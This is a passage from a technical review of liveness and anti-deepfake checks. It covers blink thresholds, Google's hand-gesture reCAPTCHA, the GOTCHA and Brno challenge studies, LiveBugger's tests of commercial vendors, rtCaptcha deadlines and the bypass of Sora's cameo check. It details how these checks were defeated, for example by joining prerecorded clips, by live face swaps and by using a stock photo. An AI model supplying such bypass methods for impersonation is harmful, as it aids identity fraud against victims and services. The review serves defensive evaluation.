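Dewi, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting eye aspect ratio for strong eye blink detection*, calculated a separate eye threshold for each video, halfway between the values for fully open and fully closed eyes. The thresholds ranged from 0.21 to 0.29 across four videos. With the usual threshold of 0.2, the software detected only 42 blinks in one video where human annotators had marked 61. Dewi and colleagues expected people with small eyes or glasses to need a different threshold, but the threshold for their video of such people was 0.21, almost the usual value. The adjustment seems worth making for everyone, since it is hard to guess who needs it.

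This method needs values for both open and closed eyes, but a neutral pose gives only the open value. The check would have to ask for a practice blink or assume a closed value such as 0.05. With that assumed value, the midpoint for a user whose open eyes measure 0.25 would be 0.15.

The software also needs a rule for how long the measure must stay past the threshold. If noise pushes it over in 1% of frames, independently in each frame, a ten-second window at 15 frames per second (150 frames) has a 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78% chance of at least one accidental crossing. Requiring five frames in a row, a third of a second, would make an accidental pass almost impossible. Real errors are not independent, because a shadow or a badly placed landmark can last for many frames, but the requirement still removes brief flickers. It suits head turns and smiles better than blinks, most of which last less than a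 third of a second.

### Google's hand-gesture test

In June 2026 Google began testing a version of reCAPTCHA, its tool for keeping bots off websites, that uses hand landmarks alone. The site asks for camera access and tells the user to make a gesture, such as a wave. According to Google's *Hand gesture verification* page, the software takes 21 hand-knuckle coordinates from the video. Tom's Hardware's *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* reports that these follow MediaPipe's layout. Google has not published how it turns the points into a decision. In the simple method that Zhang and colleagues describe, the software uses the joint angles to determine whether each finger is straight or bent, then looks up the combination in a list of gestures, though recognising a wave would require a sequence of frames.

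The test is meant to confirm that a person is present without identifying them. Google promises that it never links the videos to a user's identity, deletes them after the check and records no sound. Privacy Guides' *Google Wants to Scan Your Hand for its reCAPTCHA* (2026) objects that nobody outside Google can verify the deletion, and mentions research in which hand gestures identified people with 99% accuracy. If that result holds for ordinary webcam video, the footage could identify users, and their anonymity depends on what Google does with it. Android Authority's *Google wants you to prove you're human* (2026) adds that, according to the same page, Google stores the information it collects under its general privacy policy, so it is unclear what Google keeps.

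A user on X, quoted in Biometric Update's *Google brings liveness detection to anti-bot verification*, argued that Google's hand-gesture test would make basic web use harder for people with hand disabilities or poor lighting. Google says that visual and audio puzzles remain available and that it is developing more accessible alternatives. Privacy Guides objects that the new test achieves little if bots can choose the old puzzles too. This objection is strong, but it applies to any check with an easier alternative, and removing the alternative would shut some people out. In Regula's *Google's New Hand-Gesture CAPTCHA* (2026), an executive of the company, which sells identity checks, says that alternatives must be ready when the feature is released.

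The test also had a more basic weakness, because people passed it within days using a still stock photo of a hand, according to Tom's Hardware. Software can locate landmarks in a photo as well as on a real hand, so landmarks alone could not show that the hand was alive, and any other evidence the software used was not enough. As of July 2026, Google had not said whether it would release the test generally.

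### Why a swapped face gives the same measurements

A live face swap keeps the operator's movements, so the software gets much the same measurements from the victim's face. If the operator turns 35°, the software measures a yaw of about 35°. If the operator shuts their eyes, the eye aspect ratio falls below the threshold. The landmarks don't show whether the face belongs to the person who moved.

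More accurate landmark detection would reject fewer honest users, but it would also track a swapped face more faithfully. Even a perfect landmark detector would accept every face swap whose operator followed the instructions. Firc and colleagues therefore treat a movement check alone as insufficient, and use the actions to cause flaws in the image that their deepfake detectors can find.

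## Which actions expose a face swap?

Some checks use certain actions because face-swap software draws them badly. During a head turn, for example, a detector or a person watching looks for flaws such as a smeared cheek or a visible edge around the face.

Requested actions can help detectors, which do poorly on fakes from unfamiliar software. Drtil cites a detector with an AUC of 0.994 on fakes made by the method it was trained on, but 0.491, no better than guessing, on fakes made by another. A service cannot know which program an attacker will use. But if an action causes large flaws in the output of most programs, a detector may notice them even in fakes from a program it was not trained on.

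### Why some actions break a swap

*GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022) describes the steps that most live face-swap programs share. The program finds the operator's face in the webcam frame, locates its landmarks and rotates the face into a standard position. A neural network then draws the victim's face with the same pose and expression. The program rotates the drawing back, lays it over the operator's head, blends the edges and adjusts the skin colour. Some programs also segment the image to separate the face from anything in front of it, such as a hand. The program must repeat these steps about 15 times a second for a video call to look live.

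Profile views were hard for face-swapping software for two reasons, according to Kahn's *Business execs are facing a new threat* (2022). Most people have few pictures of themselves from the side, so the network has little to learn from. The software also uses facial landmarks to position the swapped face, and a 90° turn hides half of them. In August 2022 Metaphysic, a London startup that makes deepfakes, used DeepFaceLive to turn a volunteer into various celebrities. Most of the faces were impressive from the front but became distorted at a full 90°, according to The Next Web's *Want to spot a deepfake video caller?* (2022).

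To test how much the training data matters, Mittal and colleagues trained five versions of a swap for one person, four on videos of the head moving in a single direction (left, right, up or down) and one on a video covering all four. The first four versions drew the face well only over a limited range of angles. The fifth did well in every direction, so the weakness came from the training data rather than the network.

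When a hand passes in front of the face, a program without a segmentation step draws the victim's face over the whole area where it expects a face, so the hand partly vanishes or blends into the skin. Fast movement makes this worse. Most programs draw each frame with little reference to the ones before it, so the swapped face can jump about as the hand passes.

Pressing a finger into the cheek dents the skin. Landmarks give only a rough outline of the face, and Mittal and colleagues found that face swaps failed to reproduce a deep dent even when the software had 468 landmarks.

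Changing the light can expose a face swap because the attacker usually sets the colour correction before the call to suit the room. When a phone's flash lights part of the face, the correction no longer matches, and an edge appears around the fake. A service can also change the light without asking the user to do anything. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that software can make the user's screen flicker in a chosen pattern, which a real face reflects. A deepfake shows the reflection too late or not at all.

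The profile weakness should last longer than the hand weakness. An attacker who lacks profile pictures has to solve the problem again for each victim, whereas one developer who adds a good segmentation step solves the hand problem for every attacker who uses the program. Yisroel Mirsky, who heads the Offensive AI Lab at Ben-Gurion University, told Kahn that a network needs thousands of examples of an unusual action to imitate it, and that one trained on a pencil passing in front of a face would probably still fail on a mug. This is true of a network that has to draw the mug. A segmentation step leaves the camera's own pixels in place, so it can handle a mug as long as it separates the mug from the face.

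These actions all work by disrupting software that draws a face, so they would not expose a physical robot face, as Chen and Xu point out.

### DF-Captcha and the four tests of D-CAPTCHA

Mirsky set out the idea in *DF-Captcha* in August 2022. Mirsky argues that an attacker's software will always have gaps because it is hard to collect data on many unrelated activities while also perfecting the face, and because networks that draw one thing very realistically are poor at simulating everything else. The paper therefore proposes tasks that involve physics, such as spilling water or bouncing an object, and tasks that the training data is unlikely to cover, such as folding an ear.

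Mirsky's evidence was limited to a single photo animated with face reenactment software. The software ran at 35 frames per second, and the video looked realistic until the operator attempted the requested tasks. The paper shows screenshots of the failures but reports no accuracy figures.

*DF-Captcha* also argues that the defender will stay ahead because inventing a new task is easier than training software to fake it. This seems too optimistic for an automatic check. The proposed detector learns to recognize a genuine performance from recordings of other people doing the same task, so the defender also has to collect data for each new task. Honest users must also be willing to do the task, and few would agree to one like spilling water on a desk to open an account.

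In 2023 Yasur, Mirsky and colleagues tested this kind of check on voice calls with a system called D-CAPTCHA. The caller must perform a task, such as humming a tune or talking while clapping, and the reply must pass tests of realism, identity, task and time. A detector trained on fake and genuine speech judges realism, and the reply must start within about a second. The task test catches an attacker who stays silent. The time test forces the attacker to use software that works live, which is usually worse than software that can process a whole recording. An attacker can still turn off the voice converter and clap without sounding like the wrong person, because a clap has no voice in it. The identity test also did worse on coughs and hums, which have little voice in them.

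Yasur and colleagues recorded 20 volunteers and used the best of five voice converters to make fakes. In a separate listening study, that converter's clips fooled listeners 46% of the time, even though the listeners expected fakes. They then ran the realism, identity and task tests together on 3,317 genuine replies and 8,758 fake ones, with each test set to raise a false alarm 1% of the time. The system was 91% to 100% accurate, depending on the task. The best detector for ordinary speech, set to the same false alarm rate, was 71% accurate and caught 66% of the fakes.

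This is good evidence that provoking errors can work, but the results depended heavily on the detector. The detector with the highest AUC on ordinary speech fell from 0.952 to 0.538, close to guessing, when callers talked while clapping. Another, based on a simpler statistical model, rose from 0.949 to 0.978 on the same task. A strange sound can also make a genuine recording look suspicious, so a task helps only if it raises suspicion of fakes more than of genuine users. For video, Yasur and colleagues offered only screenshots of one reenactment program failing.

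### GOTCHA's eight challenges

Mittal and colleagues provided the first large set of measurements for faces. They filmed 47 people sitting normally and then performing eight challenges: moving the head, covering the face with a hand, putting on sunglasses, putting on a face mask, pressing a finger into a cheek, sticking out the tongue, changing expression, and sitting under a flashing light. They then used three programs to make fakes of each person impersonating each of the others. LIA is a reenactment program, while FSGAN and DeepFaceLab swap faces. FSGAN works on any target without further training, but DeepFaceLab needs a model trained for each target. The collection has 56,247 clips, including 409 genuine ones.

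For the human test, 43 judges were chosen from 60 recruits because they could identify common flaws. Each judged 45 clips of about 10 seconds, deciding whether the person had performed the action and rating how fake the clip looked. The clips came from the two swapping programs, because LIA's failures on most challenges were obvious to anyone. The impostors resembled their targets in sex, complexion and facial structure. The judges' scores had an AUC of 88.6%, and the best threshold classified 81.2% of clips correctly.

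The challenges raised the average fakeness score of the DeepFaceLab clips by 25%, but they also raised the score of genuine clips by 12%. The flashing light caused the most confusion, and judges mistook some genuine clips for fakes. An action that reliably damages a fake can therefore still be a poor choice if it makes honest users look odd.

Two existing deepfake detectors failed on these clips, with AUCs of 50.0% and 53.7%. Mittal and colleagues trained their own model to score image quality, and added software to check whether the clip showed the requested action. This automatic score reached an AUC of 80.1%. It compares a fake with a genuine recording of the target performing the same action, which an enrolment service would not have.

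The table gives the results for each challenge. The first two columns are for DeepFaceLab, the most realistic of the three programs. The last column is the average combined score for all three, where a higher score means the fakes did worse.

| Challenge | Fakes that showed the action | Loss of image quality | Combined score, three programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 10.3% | 13.0% |
| Move the head | 97.6% | 17.0% | 26.5% |
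| Flashing light | 51.6% | 19.7% | 49.1% |
| Change expression | 30.1% | 14.7% | 61.3% |
| Put on sunglasses | 51.8% | 11.6% | 67.7% |
| Stick out the tongue | 20.3% | 15.5% | 82.0% |
| Put on a face mask | 22.0% | 33.0% | 82.6% |
| Press a finger into the cheek | 20.3% | 24.0% | 82.7% |
| Cover the face with a hand | 11.2% | 12.4% | 91.4% |

Covering the face with a hand was the strongest challenge, mainly because the software measured how much of the face was visible. In nearly nine out of ten fakes, that measurement did not change as it should have when the hand passed, probably because the face-swap program had painted the face over the hand. An attacker whose program leaves the hand visible would avoid most of this disadvantage. Image damage contributed little to the score, since quality fell by 12.4%, compared with 10.3% when there was no challenge.

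Head movement had the opposite result. Almost every fake showed the movement, and the loss of quality rose from 10.3% to 17.0%. The movements were probably gentle, because participants turned only as far as was comfortable and the software accepted anything over 10° in each direction. The result is therefore weak evidence about turns to full profile.

The figure for expressions is low partly because the test was strict. The software compared the range of emotions it recognised in the fake with the range in the genuine clip, and counted the action as missing if they differed by more than a set amount. A check that only measures whether the corners of the mouth moved would probably accept many more fakes.

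Mittal and colleagues also built a stronger attack by training DeepFaceLab for about three weeks on more varied pictures and adding a segmentation step made for the target. This version resisted many of the challenges, especially those that covered the face. They had expected this and proposed asking for several actions in a row. After four challenges, the improved fakes received fakeness scores close to 90% from both the judges and the automatic scoring, compared with the judges' threshold of 37% for calling a clip fake. The test covered only ten identities.

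Twenty-five of the participants rated how willing they would be to perform each of the eight actions to prove their identity in an online meeting. Head movement rated highest, followed by covering the face with a hand, and the tongue and the flashing light rated lowest. The detection results for the hand are now mainly of historical interest because most of the face-swap programs tested lacked segmentation.

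### The Brno study of 2026

Firc and colleagues tested newer software in live sessions and published the results in October 2026. Six volunteers each recorded 6 genuine sessions and 12 with a swapped face, 108 in all. Half of the attacks used DeepFaceLive and half used FaceFusion, which needs only reference photos of the victim. For FaceFusion, the researchers supplied four photos of each victim and turned on its segmentation step, called an occlusion mask. They fed the fakes to the check through a virtual camera. The volunteers impersonated 24 people, chosen to match them in gender and ethnic group because a mismatch is the easiest way to spoil a swap.

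Each session began with two seconds of holding still. The user then performed five, six or nine random actions from four categories:

- **Pose**: turning or leaning the head.
- **Expression**: smiling, opening the mouth or moving the eyebrows.
- **Hand covering**: putting a hand over an eye, the nose or the mouth.
- **Combined**: two requirements at once, such as covering the mouth while turning left.

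A deepfake detector called UCF, which had not trained on either program, scored every frame. While users held still, its AUC was 0.878 (95% confidence interval 0.819 to 0.963). Averaging its scores over all the actions in a session raised the AUC to 0.988 (0.966 to 1.000), a gain of 0.110 (0.032 to 0.161). Using only the first five actions gave an AUC of 0.987.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the actions themselves. The still part is a single two-second clip, while the active part averages five to nine clips, and averaging reduces random errors whatever the user is doing. If the detector's scores follow a normal distribution and the errors in different clips of a session have a correlation of 0.5, averaging six clips of a user holding still would raise the AUC from 0.878 to about 0.94. If the correlation were only 0.12, averaging would explain the entire rise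 to 0.988. The errors probably correlate more strongly than that, because the face, the room and the swapped identity stay the same, so the actions most likely helped. A second group of sessions in which users held still for as long as the actions take would show how much.

The results for each category compare single clips, so they don't have this problem. The table shows the AUC and, in brackets, the change from holding still.

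| Category | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion with its mask on |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Expression | 0.871 (+0.024) | 0.924 (+0.015) |
| Pose | 0.927 (+0.080) | 0.943 (+0.033) |
| Hand covering | 0.882 (+0.035) | 0.840 (−0.069) |
| Combined | 0.932 (+0.085) | 0.867 (−0.043) |

Pose did best against FaceFusion and came within 0.005 of the combined actions against DeepFaceLive, so it has the highest average over the two programs. Expressions did not clearly help. Hand covering made the detector worse against FaceFusion, and the combined actions, some of which include a hand, tended to do the same.

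The intervals around these changes are wide. The interval for pose against DeepFaceLive runs from −0.013 to +0.166, which is consistent with a large improvement or none. Seven of the eight intervals include zero and overlap heavily, so the study does not establish a ranking. The exception is hand covering against FaceFusion, with an interval from −0.180 to −0.017, but this result could be due to chance. If no action had any effect and the eight comparisons were independent, at least one interval would exclude zero about 34% of the time.

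There is good reason to expect the hand result, however, because FaceFusion's mask keeps the real hand in the picture, so the flaws that Mittal and colleagues saw in 2022 would not appear. Firc and colleagues did not run FaceFusion with the mask off, so they cannot attribute the drop to the mask. The drop may also occur partly because a hand hides some of the fake skin that the detector would have examined, or makes genuine users look suspicious.

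An earlier version of the Brno check gave hand covering more weight than small changes of expression because Drtil considered it the more complex action. Against FaceFusion, this would have given the most weight to one of the least useful scores. Popular advice also puts too much weight on hand covering. IBTimes UK's *What Is The Three-Finger Test?* (2026) describes a scammer whose fake face failed when the other person on the call asked to see three fingers in front of it. The trick evidently still works on some software, but clips of scammers failing are much more likely to spread than clips of them passing, so the test's popularity doesn't show how often it works.

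The Brno result for the detector is also more favourable than that of Mittal and colleagues, who found that existing detectors did no better than guessing on people performing actions. The two studies used different detectors and different fakes, so an off-the-shelf detector may not benefit from the actions.

### How long the reply takes

The Brno check also measured the time from the end of one action until the user satisfied the next request. The median was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive. All six volunteers were slower with a swapped face, by 0.2 to 1.6 seconds. If swaps had no effect on speed, this would happen in only one of 64 studies.

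Response time is a weak test for single actions, with an AUC of 0.653. Averaging it over a session raised the AUC to 0.732, which still means that in about 27% of random pairs of one genuine and one fake session, the genuine one would be slower. A service that rejected slow users would turn away many honest ones, particularly people who read the instructions slowly or have trouble moving.

Response time was most useful for hand covering, where its AUC was 0.800. The image detector did worst against FaceFusion on the same action, so the two signals may make up for each other's weaknesses. Firc and colleagues do not report how well the two signals work together.

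The extra time includes the delay from drawing the fake and passing it through the virtual camera. An attacker with a faster computer could reduce this delay, and a slow connection would make an honest user take longer to respond. The researchers therefore advise each service to measure normal response times on its own system. They excluded sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were, so the real gap between attackers and genuine users could be larger or smaller.

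### What six volunteers can show

The complete Brno check accepted 2 of 72 attacks and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions. These counts are too small to estimate its error rates precisely. Even if every session were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0.3% to 10% for attacks accepted and from about 3% to 26% for genuine sessions rejected.

The sessions are not independent, because each volunteer contributed 18 of them. If all four rejections came from the same person, the check rejected that person two times out of three and never rejected the other five. A retake does little for somebody whom the check consistently misjudges. If the rejections came from four different people, anyone might fail now and then, and a retake would usually solve it. The researchers do not say which it was.

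The check's own rules may also have caused some of the rejections. A session fails permanently if the detector is highly confident that any single frame is fake. At about 15 frames per second, a one-minute session has about 900 frames that the detector could misjudge, and each extra action adds more. This could be why the complete check rejected 11% of genuine sessions even though the averaged scores separated real from fake almost perfectly.

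Leaving out sessions that timed out affects both rates. A session that times out has failed the check, so counting these sessions would raise the share of genuine sessions rejected and lower the share of attacks accepted.

Testing six volunteers was enough to show that the approach can work on current software, but not how often the check would fail for the public. No single volunteer produced the result, since the AUC for the actions stayed between 0.983 and 0.998 when the researchers left out each one in turn. But the volunteers all came from one broad ethnic group and were aged 24 to 51. If one person in ten has some trait that confuses the detector, a random group of six has a 53% chance of including nobody with it. The study also covered only two swapping programs and one powerful graphics card, and all the sessions took place in diffuse daylight.

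### Implications for expressions and head poses

What the Brno study implies for CHARCHA's expressions and head poses is an inference, because its volunteers did not take CHARCHA's test.

Smiles and squints probably do little to expose a swap. In the Brno study, expressions raised the detector's AUC by only 0.024 and 0.015. For smiles against DeepFaceLive, the AUC was 0.643, compared with 0.847 for holding still. The smile figure comes from too few clips to rely on, but it gives no reason to think smiling is an exception. Swapping programs train on many ordinary photos, in which people are often smiling.

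Head turns look more promising, but the support is modest, with gains of 0.033 to 0.080 and intervals that include zero. The 2022 tests suggest that the angle matters. DeepFaceLive distorted faces at 90°, while the Brno check accepted a turn once it passed roughly 30°. A wider turn might expose more, but it also makes landmarks harder for the check's software to track, and neither study compared angles.

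If CHARCHA draws its six actions at random, one user may get several head poses and another mostly expressions. A detector would then have more evidence from one session than from the other. A designer could fix this by requiring a minimum number of head turns in every session and randomizing their order and direction.

These gains all depend on a detector, and Agarwal and colleagues don't describe one. Without one, CHARCHA could reject a swap only if the face-swap software failed to reproduce the movement. The 2022 results suggest that this sometimes happened with expressions, but all 72 attack sessions in the Brno results had completed every requested action, so a check that looked only at movement would have accepted them all. The researchers discarded attacks that ran out of time, however, so such a check might not accept every attempt.

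CHARCHA leaves out hand covering. This would have looked like a serious compromise in 2022, when hand covering was the strongest of the eight challenges. If the Brno result holds for other programs with occlusion masks, CHARCHA loses much less by omitting it.

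## Do a random order and a short deadline keep fakes out?

CHARCHA picks the actions at random, so an attacker cannot know in advance which ones to film. It also allows only ten seconds for each action, which limits the time an attacker has to fake it once the request appears.

How well these defences work depends on the attacker's method. The simplest attack is to replay a finished video of the victim. A better prepared attacker keeps a short clip of each action and assembles them in the order the service requests. The most capable attacker performs the actions live while software swaps the victim's face onto their own.

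### Counting the sequences

If a check draws k actions in order from a pool of m and never repeats one, there are m × (m − 1) × … × (m − k + 1) possible sequences. CHARCHA draws six actions. Agarwal and colleagues show seven possible actions in their figure, which gives 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 5,040 sequences, but mention nine in their study, which gives 60,480. A replayed recording of six actions would therefore have a 1 in 5,040 or 1 in 60,480 chance of matching the requested sequence.

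Those odds protect a service only if it limits the number of attempts. If CHARCHA blocks accounts but not faces, an attacker can keep submitting the same recording from new accounts. Running one 87-second test at a time, the attacker would have a 50% chance of a match after about three and a half days with seven actions, or six weeks with nine. Running many sessions at once would shorten this.

The count also assumes that each part of the recording satisfies only one request. Some participants in CHARCHA's study tried a jumble of movements. If a jumble like that had an independent 50% chance of satisfying each of the six requests, it would pass one test in 64, however large the pool.

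Having more possible sequences does not stop an attacker who assembles clips. Going from three requests to six, drawn from a pool of nine, raises the number of sequences from 504 to 60,480, but nine clips, one for each action, still cover them all. The attacker's only remaining problem is that the picture may jump at the five joins between six clips. A service can look for these jumps by checking whether the video is continuous. Agarwal and colleagues do not describe such a check in CHARCHA.

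Clips of a stranger squinting or turning on cue used to be hard to find, which gave services some protection even without a continuity check. Face swaps and reenactment removed that protection, because an attacker can now make every clip from one photo.

### LiveBugger's test of commercial services

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, Li and colleagues measured how much a random order helps in practice. They built LiveBugger, a framework that makes deepfakes to suit a particular liveness check and records how far they get through it. It assumes that the attacker has one photo of the victim and no inside knowledge of the service. The team tested the checks that six leading Chinese vendors sell to app developers, and identified the vendors only by initials.

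They measured four rates:

- **Liveness evasion rate**: the share of fakes that met any voice or action request and got past the detection of photos and replays.
- **Anti-deepfake evasion rate**: the share that got past the deepfake detector, which only two of the six vendors had.
- **Face matching rate**: the share that the service matched to the victim.
- **Overall evasion rate**: the share that did all of this at once, which is the service's APCER for these fakes.

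A video generator used at enrolment has no earlier picture to match, so a fake would face one fewer obstacle. The table shows the overall evasion rates for the most successful deepfake programs.

| Type of check | What the user submits | Services tested | Overall evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | One photo | 5 | 56% and 78% on two services, over 95% on two others |
| Silent | A video, with no request | 5 | Over 40% on every service, over 90% on one |
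| Voice | A video of the user reading out random digits | 4 | Over 60% on one service |
| Action | A video of the user performing a random sequence | 2 | 80% on one service |

On two services, fake photos passed the image check more often than genuine ones, 78% versus 68% on one and 56% versus 42% on the other. The comparison favors the fakes, because Li and colleagues made them from pictures that had already passed the same check. But these services were also turning away many honest users. The vendor called TC in the study had the most resistant image check, and it rejected 58% of genuine photos.

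The deepfake detectors were erratic. The detector from the vendor BD stopped every fake from one older program, but it passed about 60% of the fakes made with another program, FaceShifter, and only 37% of genuine videos.

### Why random requests added so little

Li and colleagues found that random digits and random action orders added only marginal security, because the services did not check whether each frame followed from the last. They tested for this check by submitting ordinary face videos and then the same videos with the frames in scrambled order. If both sets passed about equally often, the service lacked the check, and this was true of all six vendors' services.

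Joining prerecorded clips was therefore enough. Five volunteers recorded each action once, and LiveBugger joined the recordings in the requested order and used the result to drive a fake of the victim. The attacker needed no video of the victim and could use the same recordings for every victim.

The voice checks had a similar gap. BD recognised the spoken digits and examined the face separately, so LiveBugger could add a synthetic voice to a video whose lip movements didn't match. BD advertised lip reading, but a video with no lip movement still passed. A fourth vendor, CW, compared the lips with the digits, and its overall evasion rate fell to zero. When Li and colleagues drove the fake with a new recording of someone speaking the right digits, the rate rose to about 60%. Longer strings of digits made no difference.

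At the vendor HW, the evasion rate stayed around 80% whether the service requested one action or four. If each action had independently stopped a fifth of the fakes, only about 41% (0.8⁴) would have passed all four. The steady rate suggests that the same fakes failed every time, perhaps because of a poor source photo, and that the rest could have passed any number of actions. Which action the service requested did not matter either, although fakes looked worse when turning or looking up than when blinking.

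There is less evidence for comparing silent and action checks. HW had no silent check, and BD's action check could not process the test videos because of an encoding fault. That left TC, which offered only blinking and opening the mouth and requested at most two actions. A German vendor provided a second comparison, in which 84% of fakes passed its silent check and 82% passed its action check. We can conclude little from either result about a pool of nine actions, but the small pool doesn't explain why the fakes passed, since the joined clips followed whatever order the service chose.

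One vendor's demonstration app did check continuity, and it flagged the joined clips as an attack with a confidence of 0.99. Li and colleagues then drove the fake with a single unbroken recording made after the request appeared. The app's confidence fell to around 0.5, its threshold for calling a video an attack, but they could not reliably get past it.

Li and colleagues also used volunteers' own accounts to attack four ordinary apps that relied on these vendors' checks, and succeeded on all four. One app, from an airline with 30 million users, asked the user to shake their head, and the fake did so.

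### Unequal errors

The LiveBugger study also ran genuine videos through two silent checks, using 100 from each group compared. TC's liveness test accepted 78% of women's videos and 46% of men's, while BD's accepted 96% and 74%. TC's accepted 67% of white people's videos and 43% of those of people of colour, while BD's accepted 89% and 82%. BD's deepfake detector favoured people of colour, passing 72% of their genuine videos and 58% of white people's, so BD's check as a whole slightly favoured them too.

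Li and colleagues conclude that attackers could use such gaps to choose their victims. That may be true, but they measured the gaps only on genuine videos, so the direct evidence is that some honest users are rejected more often than others. On TC's service, a genuine male user was more than twice as likely as a genuine female user to fail the liveness test. A test with fakes would be needed to show whether fakes of women also passed more often.

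### Later tests, and who draws the order

LiveBugger's percentages come from tests of services and deepfake software from 2022 or earlier, and the vendors have had time to respond. One announced a deepfake detection project after seeing the results. Two later studies of mobile apps found more basic weaknesses but did not repeat the measurement.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) examined apps in which the phone films the face and a server judges it. Most of the apps, including some with billions of downloads, were vulnerable to at least one of four types of attack. An attacker might need only a photo of the victim. *Living a Lie* (2024) analysed 18 software libraries that app developers use for face recognition and found security flaws in more than half, mainly in the liveness check. Attackers could exploit these flaws without a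 deepfake. The study found the libraries in 802 apps and estimated that the flaws affected about 40% of those apps.

*Living a Lie* also compares how the libraries generate their action sequences. In von Ahn and colleagues' definition of a CAPTCHA, the verifier's random choices are the only thing the attacker isn't allowed to know. If the app on the user's phone picks the order, whoever controls the phone can learn it early or change it, so that condition fails. The Brno check avoids this by picking the actions on the server, while the browser only films the user and displays the instructions. Agarwal and colleagues do not specify where CHARCHA picks its actions.

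### The deadline in rtCaptcha

A deadline works only if faking an answer takes longer than giving a real one. Uzun and colleagues built rtCaptcha around this idea in 2018. They assumed that software could already produce a convincing face and voice, and tried to keep it from working out what to say in time. The user reads a CAPTCHA aloud on camera, and the server measures how long the user takes to start speaking after it appears. This gives the attacker less time than timing the whole answer would.

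The researchers tested spoken answers to CAPTCHAs with 31 volunteers, who also blinked and smiled on request for comparison. People began to answer the CAPTCHAs after 0.93 seconds on average and got 89.2% of them right. They answered 98.57% of the challenges in under three seconds, and the slowest answer to a CAPTCHA took 3.74 seconds. Blinks and smiles took longer to register, partly because of how the software detected them, so a check that uses physical actions will probably need a longer deadline than one that uses speech.

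Uzun and colleagues cite CAPTCHA-solving software that was right 34.38% of the time and took 6.22 seconds on average. They also sent their CAPTCHAs to a commercial service that pays people to solve them. The service got 96.2% right but took at least 10.75 seconds. They conclude in their abstract that an attacker would have to solve the CAPTCHA in under two seconds to appear human, which even the best methods could not do.

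In their security analysis, Uzun and colleagues set the deadline at five seconds rather than two so that honest users would rarely miss it. Their table of earlier results includes software that solved eBay's CAPTCHA, one of those the volunteers read, 48% of the time in 2.31 seconds. Adding the 1.1 seconds they allow for the quickest voice synthesis gives 3.4 seconds, which is within the deadline. At least one of two attempts would succeed 73% of the time. A two-second deadline would have stopped this attack, but it would also have shut out the slowest honest users. Biometric Update reported that year that the fastest machines took six to ten seconds, which leaves out these quicker results.

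*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and bots solve the tests that websites use. People were almost always slower and less accurate than bots, according to TechSpot's account of the study. If software can read a challenge faster than a person can, no deadline that people can meet will keep it out.

CHARCHA never had this protection, because it displays its requests openly. Its ten-second limit is also generous, since the live swaps in the Brno study typically needed about four seconds. Attackers still can't spend minutes rendering a fake after seeing a request, so they must use software that works live or prepare every clip beforehand.

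Uzun and colleagues also excluded live reenactment, the threat that matters most for CHARCHA, because it needs a human for every attack and so does not scale. That reasoning is fair for criminals who want to take over thousands of phones, but not for someone who wants to enrol one classmate's face and can spend two minutes on it. Enrolment also weakens rtCaptcha because a new user has no stored face or voice. At login, the server compares the new face and voice samples with stored ones, but at enrolment it can only check that they seem to come from a human.

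### What stops each attacker

The table puts the three attackers against the two defences and a continuity check.

| Attacker | Random order | Deadline | Continuity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays a finished video | Stops nearly all, if attempts are limited | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
| Assembles clips | Does not stop them | Stops only those who have not prepared the clips | Catches visible joins |
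| Performs live behind a swapped face | Does not stop them | Stops only slow software | Does not stop them |

The entries for replay rest mostly on the counting argument. Li and colleagues tested ordinary replays, in which an attacker holds a photo or a screen up to the camera, only against image and silent checks. At most 4.9% passed, so those services were already good at recognising a filmed screen. A random order is more useful against an injected replay, because there is no screen to recognise.

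A continuity check has to cover the whole session. CHARCHA leaves five seconds between actions, so a service that examined only the ten-second windows would miss a jump in between. A strict check would also reject some honest users, because a poor connection can drop half a second of genuine video, which may look like a join. As a partial substitute, the Brno check stores a numerical description of the face from the first usable frame and compares later frames with it throughout the session. This would expose a change of face, but not a join between two clips of the same face.

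An attacker who performs the actions live with a swapped face doesn't need to record clips or join them together, so Firc and colleagues rely on the random order only to stop simple replays.

Suppose a check draws three actions at random from a pool of nine and allows two attempts. A replayed recording would get through about 0.4% of the time. If honest users pass each action 95% of the time, 86% would pass the first attempt, compared with 74% if the check requested six actions. The extra three actions would make many more honest users fail the first attempt and stop very few additional replays. They are worth requesting only if a detector examines the images, and even then the benefit levels off, since the Brno detector did almost as well on the first five actions as on the full sequence.

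## What happened when deployed checks met synthetic faces?

Asking for actions in a random order or setting a deadline doesn't stop an operator who performs them live while software replaces their face with someone else's. By 2022, LiveBugger's fakes had passed Chinese vendors' checks. Between September 2025 and July 2026, testers got some synthetic faces past three newer targets: OpenAI's video app Sora, the age checks on adult websites, and Google's selfie video for account access.

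Reality Defender, which ran the tests of Sora and Google, sells deepfake detection. It stands to gain customers when other companies' checks fail, and it decides which of its tests to publish. This casts little doubt on whether the fakes got through, but it is a good reason to look at what each test left out.

### Sora's cameo check

OpenAI released Sora, an iPhone app for making and sharing short AI videos, on September 30, 2025. At launch, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app blocked videos of real people, except users who had consented through a feature called cameo (later renamed characters). It also restricted all video uploads and uploads of images containing a photorealistic person. If these restrictions worked, passing the cameo check was the only way to put a real face into a video.

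In Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network*, a reporter describes a short check in which they recited a series of numbers into the camera and moved their head as the app instructed. The recording produced a good likeness of the reporter's face and body, but the voice was right only some of the time. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here*, the recording both verified the user's identity and captured their likeness, as it does in CHARCHA.

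Reality Defender beat the check within 24 hours of Sora 2's launch. *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours*, by the company's chief executive, Colman, describes the test. The app asked an operator to turn their head, say numbers and state that they were not impersonating anyone. The operator did so while software supplied the face and voice of a well-known executive or entertainer. The app accepted the fake every time, and the team then generated a Sora video of one of the celebrities. The spoken statement was unlikely to help because someone willing to fake a face would also lie about it.

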